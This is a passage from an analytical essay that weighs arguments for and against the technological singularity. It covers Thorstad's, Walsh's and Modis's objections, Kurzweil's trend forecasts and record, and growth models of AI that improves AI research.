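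Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks draws on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose that developing a new AI system takes ten months, and that AI learns to do nine months of that work instantly. The rest still takes a month, so development becomes only ten times faster. To make it a thousand times faster, AI would have to eliminate 99.9% of the development time. Thorstad suggests that mining materials, building factories and supplying energy may be among the steps that are hard to speed up. He also suggests that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible.

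Ord puts this argument in mathematical form. If a bottleneck sets a minimum time for each turn of the feedback loop, only a finite number of turns fit into any finite period, so growth cannot become infinite at a finite date, however much each turn adds. The bottleneck still allows super-exponential growth, and a tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would itself be a very large change.

The fourth consideration is that growth must slow somewhere, which hardly anyone in the debate denies. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, that densely packed circuits overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. People disagree about where growth will slow. Walsh sees no reason to think either that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence or that the limit is far above us. A limit is therefore weak evidence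 against the hypothesis unless someone can show that it is low.

Thorstad's considerations also overlap. Past growth has usually run into harder problems, bottlenecks or physical limits, which is one reason to give sustained explosive growth a low starting probability. Anyone who starts at 0.1% for that reason and then lowers the figure because of the same obstacles has counted them twice. Only evidence that the obstacles are unusually serious for AI would justify a further reduction.

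### Does performance keep pace with computing power?

Thorstad's fifth consideration is that intelligence does not rise in proportion to computing power, which makes it harder for faster computers to produce an intelligence explosion. He relies on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance rose roughly linearly. Chess programs, for example, gained about the same number of rating points in each period, even though the computers running them multiplied in power.

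Thorstad backs this up with the history of chips. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. He thinks most people will find that implausible and asks anyone who accepts it to explain what sort of intelligence they mean.

However, a straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another, as Ord illustrates with chess. Elo chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. For illustration, the table uses an assumed gain of 400 points for each hundredfold increase in computing power.

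| Computing power | Rating lead over the original program | Odds of beating the original program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 400 | 10 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 100 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 |

The second column grows linearly and the third exponentially, yet they describe the same games. A sceptic could answer that even the odds grow more slowly than computing power, since computing power must increase a hundredfold to multiply the odds by ten, but that also depends on the scale. In this example, the square of the odds would grow exactly as fast as computing power, and the cube would grow faster. Without a reason to prefer one scale, nobody can say whether performance has grown slowly.

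Percentages raise a similar problem. When a system's success rate rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, its gains in percentage points shrink, but the average number of tasks it attempts per failure grows exponentially, from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

Thorstad saw part of this difficulty and invited supporters who disliked his measures to propose others that show a consistent exponential rise. He wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. Supporters now have a good candidate in the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An hour of skilled work is easier to interpret than a rating point in chess. The research organization METR measures time horizons on a collection of routine professional computer tasks. According to Ord, they have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. When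 he was writing in 2026, the longest tasks in the collection took a person 16 hours, and METR warned that it could not estimate longer horizons.

These results undercut the claim that exponential growth in computing produces only linear progress, but they do not establish a singularity. Ord compares the time horizon to the number of tasks between failures, which would become infinite as soon as a system stopped making mistakes. Such a system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's collection, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job. If horizons have grown only exponentially, their growth also falls short of the acceleration that the singularity hypothesis requires.

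Some conclusions still hold after a change of scale. If a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that the test for this most extreme kind of growth is therefore the same for many measures of ability. But taking logarithms can change whether growth counts as super-exponential. This weakens Thorstad's fifth consideration, but it is just as much a problem for supporters who point to a steepening curve on a scale they chose.

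Some critics go further and argue that the hypothesis is meaningless because nobody can define intelligence. Thorstad told Haimes that this objection fails because a supporter could combine a hundred IQ tests, school examinations and AI benchmarks and predict that scores will accelerate far beyond the human level. If that prediction came true, it would still be worrying even if the scores did not measure intelligence.

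A better measure would be one that matters to the feedback loop, such as how much useful AI research a given amount of computing can produce. Readers of *Rebooting the singularity* argued over this in an online discussion. A critic doubted that doubling the computing power would double the research, because copies of an AI system are identical and do not bring new ideas as new colleagues do. Kirk-Giannini asked the critic to imagine a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher. The copies would start with the same training, but they could retrain and work on different problems, while a company that hired more people would eventually have to settle for less able ones. The critic accepted that a few copies would help in proportion but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all her blind spots. Neither side had measurements to settle the question, but researchers can measure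 how much research computing produces without first agreeing on a scale of intelligence.

### Walsh's doubts about self-improvement

Thorstad concentrates on growth rates, while Walsh asks why intelligence should improve itself at all. He argues that thinking faster is not the same as being more intelligent, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that sheer processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh also sees no reason why runaway growth should begin at the human level. If a tipping point exists, it might be far above that level, in which case people could build superhuman AI without setting off an intelligence explosion.

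Another argument, which Walsh considers among the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability to learn. People find it much easier to master a new skill than to become better learners in general, and raw scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over a century. When Walsh was writing in 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech and images, but that had not helped them improve their own learning algorithms, so human researchers had to do it.

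AI now contributes to its own development. Ord lists cases in which AI has found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster algorithm for multiplying matrices (a basic operation in AI), written code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them. How much difference these contributions make is an open question. Walsh's distinction is still useful, because skill at many tasks does not guarantee equal skill at AI research.

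Walsh also argues from computational complexity, the study of how much work different problems require. For some problems, the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that even exponentially faster computers cannot keep up, and others cannot be solved by any ordinary computer. He concedes that this theory is largely about the worst case, and that AI programs often use heuristics, shortcuts that work well enough in practice. But heuristics have limits too, so he expects some problems to remain beyond even a superhuman machine. This is a sound reason not to expect an all-powerful machine, but a weaker reason to doubt runaway growth, because a machine could become far better than people at AI research without being able to solve every problem.

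### The charge of religion

Other critics attack the believers as well as the belief. Mitch Kapor, a founder of the software company Lotus, made the best-known remark of this kind in an interview for *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), a *Fortune* profile of Kurzweil. "It's intelligent design for the IQ 140 people," he said, referring to the doctrine that living things show the work of a designer. He thought a "religious impulse" lay behind the expectation of an unimaginably different future, whatever numbers Kurzweil produced. Kurzweil answered that his outlook was about mathematics, not religion.

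In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity movement a cult and described its 2008 conference, where he had debated Kurzweil, as a revival meeting for the faithful. He also rejected the suggestion that people should take the idea seriously because successful people believe in it. He wrote that he knew intelligent Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

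That last point, that the intelligence of believers does not make a claim true, is sound, but it applies equally to his own charge, since their fervour does not make the claim false. People may hope for a singularity because they fear death, and Kurzweil told O'Keefe that he literally intends not to die, but that hope has no effect on how fast AI improves. Walsh, a sceptic himself, regrets that the singularity has become associated with life extension, because this distracts people from asking whether machines could improve their own intelligence exponentially.

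A believer's motive can reduce the weight of their testimony, but it is not evidence against the singularity. If someone would believe in the singularity whether or not it were coming, their belief has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence either way. A strong wish for the singularity can also lead people to select favourable data, which is a good reason to check Kurzweil's curves carefully.

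Horgan's better objection compared Kurzweil's claims with what scientists were finding. Kurzweil had argued that the brain must be far simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome and the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept discovering deeper levels of complexity, and that ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had gained little from it. This counts against Kurzweil's hope of copying the brain's design within a few decades. It has less bearing on an intelligence explosion today, because AI developers have made recent progress by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, without first working out how the brain works.

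Horgan also found that not every believer fitted his description. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he compared Yudkowsky's beliefs to faith in the resurrection of Jesus. But he admitted that an earlier interview had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil, and he now called Yudkowsky "no one's follower".

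Kapor's comparison with intelligent design can be a criticism of the claim as well as of the people who make it. Intelligent design fails as science because an unspecified designer could have produced almost any organism, so hardly any discovery would count against it. The prediction that a singularity will come one day has the same defect, though predictions with dates do not. According to O'Keefe, Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1998, and one did in 1997. That success supports his judgement about computer chess but provides little evidence about runaway growth. Kapor himself had treated another of Kurzweil's forecasts as testable when he bet him $20,000 in 2002 that no computer would demonstrate human-level consciousness by 2029.

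## The case from long-running technology trends

Kurzweil (2001) derives his forecasts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. His essay of the same name presents it as a property of every evolutionary process, biological or technological. In his account, each stage produces better methods, which help to create the next stage, so progress speeds up. People also invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually runs out of potential, but a new method then takes over and growth continues.

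### A century of computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers, from the machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of about 2000. For each machine, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five kinds of hardware in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the only kind that Moore's law covers. The line curves upwards on a logarithmic scale, which means the exponential growth rate itself was rising. From 1910 to 1950, speed per dollar took three years to double. The doubling time fell to two years for the period from 1950 to 1966, and to one year by 2001.

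He explains the curve with a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N its spending on computation. Kurzweil assumes that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the total computing people do:

dW/dt = c × N × W

Here c is a constant. If spending stays level, W grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does the percentage growth rate of W, and the result is double-exponential growth. Kurzweil fitted this formula to the twentieth-century data, with t as the number of years since 1900:

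calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^(t/100) − 11)

The doubling time in this formula falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. It never reaches zero, so the formula gives a finite number for every date, which matches Kurzweil's view that growth will stay finite.

Kurzweil's underlying rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which sets no final date. One of his popular statements can suggest otherwise. He wrote in 2005 that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the pace of 2000, in 14 years and then the same again in seven. *Appendix L*, Bess's essay, notes that this schedule soon becomes absurd if the intervals keep halving. The sum 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on never passes 28, so endless progress would have to fit in before 2028. Under the doubling rule, the steps take roughly 12½, 6½, 4½ and 3½ years.

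Kurzweil's recent figures fit steady growth since 2000 better than the continued acceleration his formula implies. *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page that collects his recent statements, quotes him as saying that a dollar now buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as in 1939. The NZ Herald describes him showing the same trend over 85 years. An increase of that size over that period amounts to 56 doublings, or one every 18 months on average. His formula implies 59 doublings between 1939 and 2024. If growth had followed the formula until 2000 and then continued at that year's pace, there would have been 55 or 56.

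The newer figure fits growth that stopped accelerating in 2000 slightly better than growth that kept accelerating. But three doublings are only a factor of eight, and a comparison between a 1939 relay machine and a modern chip could easily be wrong by that much. The long exponential trend is real, but the later acceleration, which the singularity hypothesis needs, is much less certain.

### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

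AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation behind Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Kurzweil puts the capacity of one human brain at about 10^16 calculations per second, and of all living human brains together at 10^26. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That would buy a billion $1,000 machines a year, which together would match all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and each year's new hardware would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He dates the singularity to the mid-2040s because he thinks the change in the 2030s would not yet be profound enough.

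AI Impacts could find no reason why the singularity should come when machines have a billionfold advantage over humans rather than when they match them. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough without the right software. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, since brain-scanning resolution and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, but he did not show that this work would finish in time.

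The date also depends heavily on acceleration. Getting from 10^17 to 10^26 takes 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allows about 13 years for them, or one every five months. If computing power per dollar doubled once a year instead, the date would move to the 2060s. At the 18-month average since 1939, it would move to the late 2070s.

### Why a good fit proves little

Kurzweil prints R-squared beside his fitted curves. This statistic runs from 0 to 1, and values near 1 mean that the points lie close to the fitted line. In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist and forecaster Modis (2006) objects that a high value does not show that an exponential fits better than other curves. He would rather compare how far the data lie from each of the rival curves.

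The usual rival is the logistic, or S-curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, compares an exponential with a logistic that has a ceiling of 100:

exponential = 100 × e^(0.1 × (t − 50))

logistic = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (t − 50)))

| Year (t) | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| 40 | 36.8 | 26.9 |
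| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 70 | 739 | 88 |
| 100 | 14,841 | 99 |

Suppose an analyst has only the logistic figures for years 0, 10, 20 and 30, and fits an exponential to them by drawing a straight line through their logarithms. The R-squared is 0.9997. With the figures for years 40 and 50 added, the R-squared is still 0.994, although the quantity is halfway to its ceiling by year 50. Extended to year 100, this second fit predicts about 4,700, while the true value is 99.

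Modis has another explanation for the double exponential, which Kurzweil finds when he divides performance by price. Modis says each of these may follow its own S-curve. A falling S-curve starts flat and then steepens, so dividing by it can make the ratio's growth speed up for a while. The ratio levels off once both curves do.

None of this shows that a ceiling is near, because early data are not enough to locate it. Modis tries to locate it from the "knee", the point where a curve seems to turn sharply upwards. From world population, US oil production and Moore's law, he estimates that growth stops at no more than 14 times the level at the knee. But he also explains that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves whenever someone rescales the graph. His estimate therefore starts from an arbitrary point and is of little use. One of his S-curve forecasts was also badly wrong.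 He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% within ten years, but about two-thirds of the world's people were online by the early 2020s.

Potapov, who defends the singularity hypothesis, accepts in *Technological Singularity* (2018) that growth follows an S-curve, but argues that this makes little difference to it. In his view, if growth starts to slow only after a few more decades, machines will by then be far more complex than today's. He is right that the timing of the slowdown matters more than whether one comes eventually. He also sees no sign that it has begun, but the table shows that this offers little reassurance.

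### Milestones from the origin of life to the computer

Kurzweil's second body of evidence covers the history of life as well as technology. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) plots important events in both by how long ago they happened and how much time passed before the next event. For example, the first complex cells appeared two billion years after life began, and the World Wide Web appeared 14 years after the personal computer. The points fall roughly on a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. Kurzweil concludes that biological evolution and technology form a single accelerating process. To show that the line did not depend on his own choice of events, he combined 15 lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

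Modis, who collected those lists, does not think they can support the argument. One consisted of his own guesses and another used dates he had supplied, and the other twelve lists strongly influenced both. A third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil then counted Modis's average of 13 of the lists as another independent source.

The plot's design also favours acceleration. Every event on it has already happened, so the gap between an event 100 years ago and the next one cannot be longer than 100 years, and recent events must have short gaps. Ancient events could have short gaps too, but people summarizing four billion years don't list events decade by decade.

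Hindsight can make important events seem to come faster over time even when their rate is constant. Suppose exactly one important event happened every year for the past 10,000 years. A modern author lists all the events of the last ten years, but only a tenth of those between 10 and 100 years old, a hundredth of those between 100 and 1,000 years old, and so on.

| Age of events in years | Events that happened | Events on the list | Average gap on the list |
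|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 year |
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 9 | 10 years |
| 100 to 1,000 | 900 | 9 | 100 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 9 | 1,000 years |

On Kurzweil's axes this list gives a line much like his, even though the pace of events never changed. An author with the same habits writing in the year 1000 would have found history accelerating towards that year. Modis raises this possibility as devil's advocate. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list, and he wondered whether anybody would remember it in a thousand years. Adding more lists does not help, because the people who wrote them all lived at about the same time and probably shared the same bias.

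Technology has surely changed faster in the last two centuries than it did in the Stone Age. But we cannot use the milestone plot to measure how much faster, or to distinguish a real acceleration from the effect of remembering recent events better than older ones.

Predicting future milestones is a stricter test than fitting past ones. Modis fitted an exponential to his 28 combined milestones, and it predicted the next five for 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and infinite change would follow within a year. Because each gap is about half the last, the milestone plot leads to a mathematical singularity, a more extreme kind of growth than Kurzweil's formula for computing implies. Infinite change did not occur. Modis's S-curve predicted the next milestone for 2033 and the one after it for 2078. Recent advances in AI may well contradict that forecast,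 but nobody defined in advance what would count as a milestone.

Biological evolution and technological progress also lack a common cause that would make them a single process. Natural selection has no goal, while engineers improve computers on purpose, with money from investors and customers. Evolutionary theory contains no rule that evolution must speed up, so the strong evidence for the theory does not support Kurzweil's law.

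### Progress outside computing

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) doubts that technology in general has accelerated at all. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the growth of information technology. But this too is one person's choice of milestones. A reader replied with a long list of things that had spread since 1957, including mobile phones, MRI scanners and satellite navigation.

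Nordmann's objection to applying trends from one field to another is better. In 2002 people could send a computer two bits a minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extrapolated from this and concluded that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann points out that each bit demanded great concentration, and that removing this obstacle would require much more knowledge of how thoughts relate to events in the brain. Fast progress in chips doesn't guarantee equally fast progress in neuroscience or medicine.

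The economist John Quiggin makes the same complaint with everyday examples. He observes in *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012) that a haircut takes as long as it did a century ago and that Americans spend more time driving to work and the shops than they did a generation earlier. Yet he takes Moore's law seriously. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), he argues that whether fast progress in computing spreads to the whole economy depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price.

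Suppose the price of computing halves. If people then buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy, so its rapid progress raises overall growth. If they buy only one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter. Computing becomes almost free, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above one, which means that spending on computing rises slightly as its price falls. He was unconvinced that a singularity was near, but he did not rule out a few years of extraordinary growth.

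JW Mason, a commenter on the 2012 review, thought there was already enough data to answer the question. Between 2001 and 2011, the stock of computers in the United States grew by 133% when adjusted for quality, but its value at current prices grew by only 3%. This supports the less dramatic outcome for that decade, but the figures don't cover later years or uses of computing that did not yet exist.

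### A law or a trend?

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, a critique of the belief that history follows discoverable laws, Popper distinguishes laws from trends. A law states what will happen whenever certain conditions hold. Farnam Street quotes his example of a thread that can bear a weight of one pound. Anyone who hangs two pounds on it can expect it to break, as with any thread of that structure in any century. A trend is a pattern in one period of history. Popper accepts that people can explain trends, but an explained trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it.

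By this standard, Moore's law is a trend. It depended on conditions such as transistors that could still shrink, customers who wanted faster chips, and companies willing to pay for a growing research effort. Nordmann adds that the industry adopted Moore's law as its road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it, which helped make the forecast come true. The law of accelerating returns covers more technologies but also depends on conditions. In his model, Kurzweil assumes that spending on computation keeps growing exponentially, which no law guarantees.

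Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, defends long-range prediction by comparing technology to a gas. Physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas very reliably without being able to predict the path of any one molecule. He argues that overall technological progress is similarly predictable, even though the fate of one company or project is not. The analogy explains how a smooth trend can emerge from messy events, but it does not show that the trend will last. Physicists can test the gas laws on many containers of gas and know when those laws break down, whereas there is only one history of technology to study.

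In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone applies Popper's critique of historicism to singularity forecasts and objects only to presenting them as science. The forecasts may still be worth making. Kurzweil could meet much of this objection by calling his law a well-documented trend and stating the conditions it depends on, so that others could monitor them.

### Will new technologies keep taking over?

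Kurzweil acknowledges that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one stalls, as happened four times between the electromechanical calculator and the integrated circuit. This is his strongest answer to Modis, because the trend in computing power per dollar continued through those changes.

Four successes are still a small sample, and Kurzweil chose computing because its growth had lasted. Modis also argues that a series of S-curves can form a larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, after which almost none were left to find. He argues that technologies replace one another quickly both at the start of the larger curve and near its end, so ever shorter product lifetimes may be a sign that growth is nearing its limit.

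Whether an exponential trend has continued also depends on what is measured. John Mashey, another commenter on Quiggin's review, pointed out that Intel's processors reached a clock speed of about 3 gigahertz in 2002 and had barely increased ten years later. Doubling every two years would have taken them to almost 100. Engineers turned to chips with several processors working side by side, which raised total computing power but helped only with tasks that programmers could divide up. Kurzweil can rightly count this as a successful change of method because total computing power rose, but a critic can also rightly say that the exponential trend in clock speed ended.

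Kurzweil's reply is testable only if he states it specifically enough. The claim that something new will eventually take over has no deadline, so no stall could refute it. In 2001 he was more specific, predicting that Moore's law would end by 2019, that three-dimensional circuits would probably come next, and that computing would not approach its physical limits this century. A proper test would fix the measure in advance, such as calculations of a stated precision per dollar, and say how long a slowdown would count as failure. If the doubling time kept getting longer for ten years, that would be strong evidence against him. Unbroken exponential growth would support the idea of replacement, but not the claim that the growth rate itself rises.

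### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil says that 86% of his 147 predictions since the 1990s were accurate, according to *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, a review of his 2005 forecasts, finds that his accuracy falls as he looks further ahead and that he rarely admits when a prediction fails.

Several of his dated forecasts have come due by 2026.

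| Forecast and year he made it | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 10^16 calculations per second (2005) | About 2010 | Nearly right: Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| Moore's law ends (2001) | 2019 at the latest | Too early, by Thorstad's transistor counts up to 2022 |
| $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second (2005) | 2020 | Missed: a $699 graphics card of that year managed about 3 × 10^13 at standard precision |
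| Computers read and understand documents on their own (2001) | 2010s | Right in substance, a little early |
| Medicine can overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing (2005) | 2010s | Missed |
| Scientists have effective models of the whole human brain (2005) | Mid-2020s | Missed |

The trade paper Computerwoche gave 2025 as his date for computers that simulate an entire brain. Counting the low-precision calculations that AI systems use would narrow the gap in the third row but not close it. His predictions have been most accurate in computing and least accurate in biology, as Quiggin and Nordmann would have expected.

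A single percentage hides such differences and gives an easy forecast about portable computers the same weight as a bold one about ageing. Perone also remarks that anyone who makes so many predictions will get a good number right. Most of the successes were about as probable under steady exponential growth as under accelerating growth, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. But they are good evidence that Kurzweil was right to expect computing to keep improving rapidly when many people did not.

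Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has three years to run. If it comes true, it will be impressive, but it will not by itself show that growth is accelerating. He has kept the date of his 2045 forecast but changed what he predicts. In 2005 he said that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. Penguin's summary of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, says that people will connect their brains to AI by 2045 and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold".

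## The case from AI that improves AI

Kurzweil's forecasts extend past curves, while the other main case for the singularity proposes a mechanism. If AI systems can do the research that improves AI, each improvement also makes them better at producing the next one. This feedback loop would have to be strong enough to make growth speed up, since computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without an intelligence explosion.

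### Good's argument

Good concluded in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. His argument covers only the first step. As Ord notes, Good assumes that the process repeats, with the first system building a second, the second a third, and so on. Even if each system is better than the last, the improvements could become smaller or take longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes the word "unquestionably", arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if one scarce input holds up the process.

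Thorstad raises the same doubt by comparing research to fishing. The best reply is that the machine's successors will also be better researchers. But neither Good's argument nor Thorstad's comparison shows whether their ability would grow faster than the difficulty of research, because neither includes estimates of the two rates. Thorstad notes that many defenders of the hypothesis now include diminishing research returns in their models.

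### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In 2010 Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis, which would supply Good's missing step. It holds that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers expects the later gains to be well above 10%, because even a small increase in ability can lead to breakthroughs. As evidence, he argues that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

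When each generation of AI improves on the last by a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises only if the generations also get shorter. At 10% per generation, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations. If each generation takes six months, that is about 36 years of steady exponential growth. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, the same improvement takes less than ten years.

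Thorstad has two objections to the Turing example. First, it is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet run out. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Second, Chalmers switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers. It is also unclear that Turing's machines had any design ability, or that the gap between him and an average person was small.

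Chalmers says that his argument works equally well with another capacity in place of intelligence, so he can meet part of the second objection by speaking of design ability throughout. The Turing example would still be weak, but a defender can drop it and measure how much better each new AI system is at AI research than its predecessor. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to carry machines far beyond people, and a measurement made today is closer to those generations than an anecdote from the 1930s or 1940s.

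### Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom puts the argument in the form of a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose that machines do the design work and that their optimization power is proportional to their intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I², which is hyperbolic growth.

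Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Programmers could simplify and copy the first computer emulation of a human brain, train a system on the entire Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts all three as plausible ways to improve AI but sees no reason to think they would improve it by many factors of ten. Bostrom also suggests that a single programming insight might produce superintelligence, or that a machine might at some point reason well enough in general to take over its own improvement. Thorstad replies that both suggestions restate the hope of an intelligence explosion without giving evidence for it.

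Developers have since made AI much better by using more data and hardware. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading systems has grown four- or fivefold every year since 2010. This progress shows that two of Bostrom's routes can improve AI more than a sceptic might have guessed. But companies used ever more resources to achieve it, so it does not show that improvement became easier.

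Bostrom's argument for falling recalcitrance relies on Moore's law. He supposes that a roughly constant design effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. If the same effort keeps producing larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I.

Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling of chip density took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

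That conclusion does not follow for chips, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, not effort per doubling. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. A doubling in 2014 therefore added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, for 18 times the effort, so the effort per transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If computers had done the chip research, and had improved at it in proportion to their transistor counts, their ability would have grown far more than the difficulty of the research.

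Bloom's finding does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's doubt that intelligence rises in proportion to transistor counts is a stronger objection, because Moore's law supports an explosion only if someone can show how hardware translates into research ability.

### The growth equation

Recent models replace intelligence with a quantity that is easier to measure, the efficiency of AI software. If efficiency, A, doubles, the same computing power can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord traces these models to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

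dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The other two symbols describe the obstacles to progress:

- λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort and is at most 1. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work or spend their time coordinating.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A reduces the percentage growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve by about 29%.

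If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is positive, efficiency grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones argued that technology had still grown exponentially because the number of people had grown too.

Now suppose that AI supplies all the research labour. The amount of labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

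dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, k, and the model reduces to the familiar equation dA/dt = kA^r, with a growth exponent of r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when λ is larger than β, meaning that the benefit of having more researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

The table shows how much depends on small differences. It assumes that λ is 0.7, k is 1 and A starts at 1.

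| β | Growth exponent, r | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold rise | Time to a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 23% longer | 23.1 | 207 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | The same | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 13% shorter | 3.7 | 4.7 |

In the last row, efficiency would become infinite after five units of time. All three cases start at the same speed, and their first doublings take between 0.65 and 0.77 units.

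The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Some authors, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose estimates appear below, use it for the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ elsewhere.

There is no agreed scale for intelligence. Measuring efficiency avoids this problem but narrows the claim. Ord says the equation describes a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows rapidly but the new ones are no cleverer than the first. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Still, an exponent above 1 would not by itself show that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The equation also leaves out the time developers need to train each new system.

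### Do ideas get harder faster than researchers multiply?

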